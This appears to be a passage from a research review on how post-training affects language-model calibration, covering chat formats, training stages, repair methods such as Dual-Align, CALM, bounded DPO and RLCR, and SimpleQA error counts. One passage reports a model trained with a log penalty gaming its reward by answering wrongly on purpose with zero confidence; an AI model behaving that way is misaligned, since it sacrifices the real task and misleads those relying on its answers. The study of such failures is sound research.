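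Neither calculation is reliable, because the test changed more than the chat format. The base models' prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a name. The chat prompt kept the instruction, but the prompt without the chat format had neither the examples nor the instruction. Without the instruction, a model may write longer answers, and the extra words can lower the geometric mean below 95%, which would make the chat format look more important than it is.

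Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on MMLU. They tested the base and post-trained versions of six models with the same plain prompt, then retested the post-trained versions in the chat format.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Error rate in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 31% |
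| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 26% |

On average, the new weights raised ECE by 0.131 and the chat format raised it by another 0.027, so the weights were the main cause overall. In the two Llama models, however, the format mattered about as much as the weights. Huang and colleagues also found that the format mattered most in the Llama family, so the share due to the weights probably depends on how each developer post-trains its models. A loss of accuracy can't explain the higher ECE, because post-training raised accuracy on the plain prompt by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

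The last column helps show how large these ECEs are, because a model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma-3-4B reached that limit in the chat format, and the Llama models were about halfway to it. This comparison assumes that the ECE covers only each model's top answer. The paper describes it as covering all four options, but under that definition a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would score only 0.21, half of Gemma-3-4B's value. The comparable figure for GPT-4 after post-training is therefore the estimate of roughly 0.15 for top answers, not the published 0.074.

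### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also lets researchers change who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model a question with one of the four options as its answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They tested every option both in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and in the user's message. They recorded confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

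The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for the stated percentage and 27 for the scale. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it.

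That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself, but it would not have picked at least three of the four answers attributed to it. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm in ordinary use, where the answers a model judges are more often right. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the position of the text may not explain the whole effect.

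The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This needs no retraining and lowered the average ECE with all three methods.

| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, post-trained, own answer | ECE, post-trained, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven-step scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

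The remedy lowered the post-trained models' ECE to below that of the base models on the scale and close to it on stated percentages. For the probability of "true", their ECE was still twice that of the base models.

Even the improved confidences were not very informative. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a program that always gave 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.19. With the remedy, the average Brier scores were 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18, so only the scale did slightly better than that. The confidences for a question's four options should also add up to 100%. Their average total was between 198% and 315% when the model appeared to have answered, and between 135% and 243% when the user did, so the remedy reduced the overconfidence but left much of it.

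### Confident errors after each training stage

Comparing base models with fully post-trained ones cannot show which stage worsened calibration, so Huang and colleagues tested every released stage of Tülu 3, an open series built on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the answer's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens and is zero when one token has all of it.

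| Stage | Questions with a confident right answer | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage sharpened the probabilities. SFT had the largest relative effect, quadrupling the number of confident errors. DPO added the most in absolute terms (363), and RLVR added another 231. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length does not explain the trend. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to DPO's growing margin between preferred and rejected responses. SFT has no such margin, so it must sharpen probabilities in some other way.

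The geometric mean may make the final figure of 13% look worse than it is. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 95% has a total probability of only 86%, so a model whose whole-answer probabilities were perfectly calibrated could still get up to 14% of such answers wrong. The steady rise from 4% to 13% at nearly constant answer length is better evidence of a change than the 13% alone.

Results for a second series, built on Mistral-7B, depend on the threshold. At a 95% threshold, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model wrote whole sentences of about ten tokens, including words such as "the" and "official" that could easily have been different, so few of its answers reached 95%. At an 80% threshold, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341.

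First-token entropy fell at both steps, from 3.15 to 1.98 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues treat it as a length-independent measure of certainty. But the first token of a sentence may be "The", so the fall could partly reflect more uniform openings. The Tülu 3 results are more convincing because the answers are short.

### Where confident answers form in the network

Huang and colleagues also examined the layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B with the logit lens. This technique applies the model's output layer to its internal state after each earlier layer, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped there. They studied only answers whose final confidence was at least 95%.

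In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the two highest logits stayed at or below 0.3 until layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within about three layers. In the post-trained model, the output token became the top-ranked one at layer 28.4 on average for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones. The base model's averages were nearly the same, at 27.9 and 27.2.

According to the paper's summary, overconfidence emerges in the late layers, but this pattern occurs in all confident answers, including right ones and those from the base model. The researchers selected answers that ended with high confidence, so a large final gap was almost guaranteed. Post-training mainly changes how many wrong answers show this pattern. In an appendix, the researchers also report that the post-trained model's entropy was already much lower at layer 16, which would mean the change begins well before the final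 layers.

When a model was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer was often among its most probable tokens for familiar subjects (TriviaQA) but not for obscure ones (PopQA). The median rank of that token on TriviaQA was 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 16 on PopQA.

The network's internal states nevertheless contained information about its errors. A simple classifier trained on the states at layers 16 and 24 of Mistral-7B separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79, both before and after ten passes of DPO. Among confident answers from the post-trained Mistral-7B, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66. Discarding the least certain fifth of those answers raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

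### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same tasks

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, with each method. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Here a program rewarded right answers, so this use of GRPO was a form of RLVR.

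The researchers trained all three copies for 1,600 steps on examples from seven tasks, then tested them on the same tasks. For the four tasks that required choosing a label, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. The other three tasks were school mathematics, TriviaQA with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA without them. For these, the model first answered, then replied "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

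| Version | Average accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly did best. The researchers sorted the starting model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten groups by confidence. In nine of them the average confidence was 1.000, although accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. After SFT, the least confident group had 61% confidence and 58% accuracy, and the next had 76% and 75%.

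Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both methods, and AUROC fell only under DPO. They explain that accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%, which automatically narrows the gap between the two. The label tasks support this explanation. A model that was always completely certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate. On these tasks, ECE was 89% to 96% of the error rate in the starting model, 94% to 98% after GRPO, and 94% to 97% after DPO. Both methods therefore moved the model slightly closer to complete certainty, even though its ECE improved.

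The explanation does not hold for TriviaQA without documents. GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 54%, yet ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. The training rewarded correct "Yes" and "No" judgments, and the model learned to reject roughly the half of its answers that were least likely to be right. Its confidence was still nearly always close to 0 or 100%, but it divided its answers between the two more accurately.

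The GRPO settings encouraged such extreme values. The coefficient β on the penalty for leaving the reference model was only 0.001. With that coefficient, in the idealised formula for reward training, an advantage of 0.01 in expected reward would multiply the odds of an answer by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before that optimum, but the penalty did little to limit movement towards it.

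### Why the studies disagree

The two most different results for SFT come from different kinds of data. Xie and colleagues trained on the tasks they tested, with the right label as the target, so log loss directly rewarded calibrated label probabilities. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions, which contain little information about how often the model is right on MMLU. SFT can therefore calibrate a model on questions like those in its training data, but this does not show that the usual instruction stage improves calibration.

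*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts a model already knew tended to make it overconfident, while fine-tuning on new facts improved calibration. A likely reason is that the model's leading answer is always right for known facts, so every such example rewards more certainty, whereas new facts include cases where the leading answer was wrong.

The mathematics and trivia results of Xie and colleagues are consistent with this, even though their SFT data consisted of right answers that the model itself had produced. They also trained the model to judge a mixture of its right and wrong answers, and their confidence score came from those judgments. The wrong answers supplied the counterexamples that the SFT data lacked.

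The length of training and the number of training examples can also change the result. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed fine-tuning for ten passes and found that a single extra pass could lower the prediction rejection ratio by as much as 0.290. This ratio is 1 when a confidence score ranks answers perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance. A study that tests only the final version may therefore miss an earlier point with better calibration, such as the one on MMLU after the first pass over OpenAssistant.

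The same model can appear well calibrated by one confidence score and poorly calibrated by another. GLM-4-9B, another post-trained model that Xie and colleagues tested, had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.086 on the four label tasks, but 0.137 to 0.315 when it judged its own written answers. SFT may also make a model use one wording consistently, which raises the probability of that wording without making the model more certain of the meaning. This could help explain why Huang and colleagues found more confident errors after SFT, while Nakkiran and colleagues, who grouped answers by meaning, found that calibration clearly worsened only after DPO.

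The disagreement about reinforcement learning has more to do with which model each study started from. Zhu and colleagues began with a model that three passes of SFT had already made worse, and they limited the later changes with LoRA. Xie and colleagues began with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and was almost certain of its labels, so its confidence had little room to rise. The Tülu 3 series starts from a well-calibrated base model, which makes the effect of each stage easier to see.

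A rise in accuracy can lower ECE even when the model becomes more confident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested OLMo-2-7B-Instruct before and after RLVR on questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 95% to nearly 100%. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On other tasks, accuracy rose by only three percentage points and ECE stayed at 0.48.

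*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) compared open models across several tasks, calibration measures and ways of computing confidence. Its first analysis found that post-training did not always harm calibration, but under stricter conditions the harm was consistent. *BaseCal* (2026) lists four proposed causes: overlap between fine-tuning and pre-training data, biased rewards, forgetting what the model learned earlier, and "preference collapse", in which the model ignores all but the preferred answer. Overlap and forgetting can occur during SFT, while the other two require training on preferences or rewards, so all four explanations can be true.

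None of these experiments varied the amount of safety data while keeping the rest of the training fixed, so they cannot measure how much safety tuning changes calibration. They show that a model can become more overconfident without safety tuning. Zhu and colleagues saw calibration worsen after SFT on general instructions. In Tülu 3, confident errors rose again during RLVR, when the reward came from programs that checked answers.

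## Experiments on restoring calibration

Some methods for restoring calibration rescale a model's probabilities after training, and others change the training itself. Temperature scaling corrects the token probabilities, while other methods leave them unchanged and have the model state a separate confidence in words. A method that works on one kind of question may fail on another, so the most informative tests use questions unlike those used to fit the method.

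### Temperatures fitted on labelled questions

The simplest repair needs a set of questions with known answers. The developer chooses the temperature τ that minimises the average log loss on the right answers *y*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\min_{\tau>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p^{(\tau)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

This is the same loss as in pre-training, but with only one number to adjust, and rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

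Anthropic's temperature of 2.5 worked on three sets of questions, but a fitted temperature does not always carry over so well. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open, preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three similar collections. They fitted each calibration method either on questions of the same kind as the test questions or on Alpaca, the set of general instructions with example answers from the LLaMA-7B experiments.

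| Model | ECE, untreated | ECE, temperature from similar questions | ECE, temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of every model, but one fitted on Alpaca raised it for two of the four models and lowered it only slightly for Mistral-7B. This is probably because Alpaca's answers are ordinary prose. Post-training may sharpen the probabilities for the next word of a reply by a different amount from those for an answer letter, and one temperature cannot correct both.

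*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, list it among the methods that read the network's hidden states. Such a predictor can flatten the probabilities that training sharpened and leave the others unchanged. It preserves the most likely token at each step but can change which of two answers has the higher confidence, so it could improve AUROC as well as ECE. However, it has to learn which states need a high temperature, and what it learns may not hold for new kinds of question.

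### The base model as a reference

A developer without labelled questions may still have the base model. If the base model is calibrated and gives the same answer as the tuned model, its confidence is a fair estimate of the probability that their shared answer is correct. The developer can use this estimate without checking the answer.

If the base model assigns a probability of 70% to one of two answer options and the post-trained model assigns it 95%, dividing the post-trained model's logits by a temperature of about 3.5 lowers that probability to 70%. Across many questions, the developer picks the single temperature that minimises the average KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the rescaled ones.

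The method fails when the models disagree. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the post-trained model gives B 90%. The post-trained model may be right in most such disagreements, but the base model's confidence in A does not measure how often. Matching the base model's probabilities would mean lowering B to 40%, but with only two options, no temperature can push the model's preferred one below 50%. The KL divergence is therefore lowest at an infinite temperature. Every question of this kind raises the shared temperature, which makes the model less confident on all the other questions.

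An earlier method, DACA, solved this by using only the questions on which the models agree. Luo and colleagues wanted to use the remaining questions too, so they examined how the answer forms inside the network. They applied the logit lens to both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the option probabilities at each layer. The probabilities differed little at any layer when the two versions gave the same final answer, but the gap jumped at some intermediate layer when their answers differed.

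Their method, Dual-Align, finds the layer *l*\* with the largest jump for each question. From there to the last layer *L*, it takes the logit *v*<sup>l</sup> of the predicted option at each layer and measures how evenly these logits are spread:

$$q^l = \frac{e^{v^l/\tau}}{\sum_{j=l^*}^{L} e^{v^j/\tau}}, \qquad S(\tau) = -\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} q^l \log q^l$$

The loss for each question mixes two goals, where *d* is the size of the jump and is at most 1:

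$$(1-d)\,\text{KL} + d\,\bigl(S_{\text{post}}(\tau) - S_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

If the models follow almost the same path, *d* is small and the developer chooses the temperature mainly to match the base model's probabilities, but if their paths diverge sharply, the developer chooses it mainly to match *S*, which doesn't depend on the two models choosing the same answer. Both cases produce a single temperature, and the developer no longer needs the base model after finding it.

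In tests with labels held back for scoring, Dual-Align calibrated models nearly as well on MMLU as a temperature fitted with labels. The gap was larger on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the ECE of two post-trained models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Gemma-3-27B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | Gemma-3-27B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.108 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.371 |
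| DACA | 0.078 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 0.269 |
| Dual-Align | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| Temperature fitted with labels | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.069 |

When Luo and colleagues matched Llama's probabilities to the base model's on all MMLU questions, including those where the models disagreed, ECE was 0.103, hardly better than without any matching. This supports the explanation of why disagreement is a problem. Dual-Align also beat DACA with each of four prompt wordings.

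It is less clear why matching *S* works. A low *S* means that one layer's logit is much larger than the rest, and equal logits at every layer would give the highest possible *S*. Yet the paper interprets a low *S* as a sign that the model commits early and then stays equally sure through the remaining layers. The paper also proves an upper bound on calibration error, but the proof comes close to assuming that the method works, because it assumes that the base model's *S* determines how the post-trained model's logits relate to its chance of being right.

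Luo and colleagues fitted every temperature on 30% of a dataset and tested it on the other 70%, so their results don't show whether a Dual-Align temperature works on questions outside that dataset. Dual-Align needs no labels, so refitting is easy, but only with access to both models' internal states. The base model must also be calibrated on the questions being asked. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models often are not calibrated when they reason step by step, and a temperature fitted to match a miscalibrated base model would reproduce its errors.

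### Training for less certain predictions

Jin and colleagues concluded from the poor transfer of temperatures that the model itself should change. Their method, CALM, fine-tunes the network while giving every token *y* in the vocabulary its own temperature τ<sub>y</sub> and its own shift *l*<sub>y</sub>:

$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau_y + l_y)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau_j + l_j)}$$

CALM solves two linked problems. The inner problem is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which finds the weights that minimise log loss on example answers, given a set of temperatures and shifts. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and shifts that maximise the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM approximates the inner solution with a few training steps.

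Maximizing entropy does not by itself calibrate a model, because a model with the highest possible entropy gives every option the same probability, however much it knows. Raising entropy moves an overconfident model in the right direction, but the outer problem sets no stopping point, and a model that was already calibrated would become underconfident. The inner problem limits the increase to some extent. The researchers also chose the training settings by searching for the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy. Computing ECE requires labels, so the method as tested still used some.

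The table shows the results on the same multiple-choice questions as before.

| Model | ECE, untreated | ECE, CALM on Alpaca | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, CALM on Alpaca | ECE, CALM on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% | 0.086 |
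| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% | 0.253 |

Training on Alpaca improved all four models' calibration on multiple-choice questions, which fitting a temperature on Alpaca had not done. Mistral-7B improved most but lost 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. Llama lost only 2.4 points on these questions but an average of 5.8 across five general tests of language ability. These two models also varied the most when Jin and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds.

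Training on similar questions gave worse results than training on Alpaca for Llama and Mistral. A plain temperature fitted on similar questions beat CALM on all four models. The labelled training set had only 2,000 questions, and training went through it five times. Training with log loss on so few answer letters probably pushed the models back towards certainty, although accuracy rose by about one to two and a half points.

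The researchers also tried CALM on free-form answers, training the models on PopQA and testing them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence by grouping sampled answers by meaning, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Most of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, while the other two models barely changed. So CALM carries over to new questions better than temperature scaling does, but its benefit varies widely between models and it can reduce accuracy.

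The calibration-aware fine-tuning from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* did worse in the same comparison. After training on Alpaca, every model had an ECE of at least 0.17 on the multiple-choice questions, and Vicuna and OLMo had a higher ECE than with no treatment.

### A ceiling on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues first tried five fixes that do not change the model's weights, such as a cautious system prompt and a majority vote over ten sampled answers. None removed more than 8.3% of a Llama model's confident errors while keeping at least 97% of its correct answers. Voting helped little because the post-trained models they tested often gave the same wrong answer each time.

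They then changed direct preference optimization (DPO) itself. Standard DPO always rewards a larger margin *u* between the preferred and the rejected response. In their version, the reward stops growing at a ceiling *M*:

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(u, M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\log V}\right)$$

*H* is the entropy of the reference model's first-token probabilities, and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Once a pair's margin reaches the ceiling *M*, its loss is constant, so the pair no longer changes the model. The ceiling is 3.8 if the reference model is certain of its first token and 1.4 if it assigns all tokens equal probability. These ceilings correspond to 98% and 80% agreement under the earlier formula for the best margin when raters disagree. The bounded loss therefore treats preferences as less reliable where the reference model was unsure.

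Huang and colleagues compared the two losses over ten passes through the data, starting from a post-trained Mistral-7B.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard | Confident errors, bounded | ECE, standard | ECE, bounded | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
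| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The ceiling reduced the number of confident errors by 35.3% after eight passes but by only 2.4% after one, so it helps most when training runs long enough to do serious damage. It also protected accuracy, which fell by almost five percentage points under the standard loss. The ceiling had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO had not widened the gap between the top two logits.

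The bounded loss mostly prevents new damage and does little to repair existing damage. The model made 1,615 errors with confidence above 95% before the experiment and 1,480 after ten passes with the bounded loss. Its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363, while its accuracy stayed the same. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 76% to 84% despite the small drop in confident errors.

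One reason may be that the ceiling is looser than it looks. The margin *u* includes the factor β, which was 0.1 by default, so a ceiling of 3.8 still lets training multiply the odds between two responses by up to *e*<sup>38</sup>. A reply of several hundred tokens spreads that change over many small steps, but for a single-letter answer the ceiling would be no real limit. The gap between the model's top two logits also stayed below 3.8, but the ceiling does not guarantee this, because the gap is a different quantity from *u*.

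Having a ceiling seems to matter more than adjusting it for uncertainty. In a smaller trial with 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors and a fixed ceiling produced 142, while nine versions of the adjustable ceiling each produced between 138 and 143.

### Asking for confidence in words

People who see only a model's text can't rescale its token probabilities, but they can ask it to state its confidence. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with RLHF stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. This suggested that such models still had usable information about their uncertainty that their token probabilities no longer showed well.

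Results on newer models are mixed. Luo and colleagues tested Tian's method on MMLU. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than raw token probability for Gemma-3-27B (0.184 against 0.238) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.153 against 0.167), but a higher one for Llama-3.1-8B (0.132 against 0.108). A fitted temperature gave a far lower ECE than either for all three models.

Post-training can also distort stated confidence, because reward models are biased towards confident responses, as Leng and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025). Even a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any response that claims 95% confidence instead of 60%. If β is 0.2, the formula for the optimum of reward training multiplies the odds of the more confident wording by *e*, or about 2.7, whether the answer is right or wrong.

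One remedy is to include stated confidence scores when training the reward model, so that it rewards high confidence only when the answer warrants it. This removes one cause of overconfidence before reinforcement learning begins, but it would not stop reinforcement learning from sharpening the token probabilities.

### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, makes honest confidence part of the goal. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and sets *c* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

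$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer, and the second is a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.20 for a stated confidence of 100%.

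If the model honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p*<sup>2</sup>. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true chance. Giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids the penalty, but the reward is zero.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would score −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. In a toy task designed to be highly uncertain, a model trained with the log penalty did this almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. A model trained with the Brier penalty was right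 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On realistic questions, the log-trained model did not fall back on deliberately wrong answers, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier-trained model.

The main experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both essential paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples. They compared RLCR with RLVR, which rewards only correctness, on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar tests of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

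| Starting model | Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | ECE, unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
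| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made confidence better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which adjusting a single temperature can barely do. On the unfamiliar tests, the OLMo model's AUROC was 0.65 after RLCR and 0.53 after RLVR.

The comparison with RLVR is somewhat unequal, because the RLVR models were not trained to state their confidence and nearly always gave a figure close to 100%. A stronger baseline adds a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this baseline had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tests, only slightly worse than RLCR, but it requires running two large models.

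Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B to skip that reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR version to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE was still 0.34. The reasoning also made RLCR's responses longer, at 249 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with 113 without it and 92 for RLVR.

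An average ECE of about 0.2 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the results vary widely between tests. On SimpleQA, where the Qwen2.5-7B models got about 12% of the questions right, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.88 to 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE was higher with RLCR than with RLVR (0.30 against 0.09). Both models got about 91% of those questions right, so the near-certain confidence that the RLVR model usually gives was almost justified. RLCR's confidence scores were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones on this test, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

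RLCR corrects the model's stated confidence, not its token probabilities. Its reward still favours the most likely answer, so in theory it should sharpen the probabilities of the answer tokens much as RLVR does, but the experiments did not measure the calibration of the RLCR models' token probabilities. After RLVR, the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, but their AUROC of 0.72 was slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. Their ranking was therefore still informative, and rescaling could make use of it.

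RLCR also gives the model no reason to abstain. If the model states its confidence honestly, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, which is more than zero. The trained model therefore answers hard questions with low confidence instead of declining them, and users must choose the confidence level below which they reject an answer.

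## Counts of correct, wrong and declined answers in current models

Few people outside the developers can see a current model's token probabilities, but anyone can ask it factual questions and count the correct, wrong and declined answers. Developers and independent testers publish such counts, though they define their measures differently and often leave out one of the three numbers.

### OpenAI's SimpleQA results

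To illustrate their case against accuracy-only scoring, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA: o4-mini and its 2025 successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when answering | 24% | 46% |

The newer model's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its share of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower. If a right answer adds 1 point, o4-mini scores higher only when a wrong answer subtracts less than about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%.

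The 2-point lead is also small for this test. With 4,326 questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions have real problems, such as ambiguity or websites that disagree on the answer. Neither chance nor flawed questions could explain a 49-point difference in wrong answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA, without web search, for these two models and five others. For the two small models, the hallucination rates equal the shares of wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues give, so in this test the term must mean wrong answers divided by all questions. Subtracting the accuracy and the hallucination rate from 100% therefore gives the share of questions the model declined.

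| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined (derived) | Accuracy when answering (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

Of the seven models, only gpt-5-thinking and o3 got more questions right than wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted 1 point, the other five would score below zero, lower than a model that never answered.

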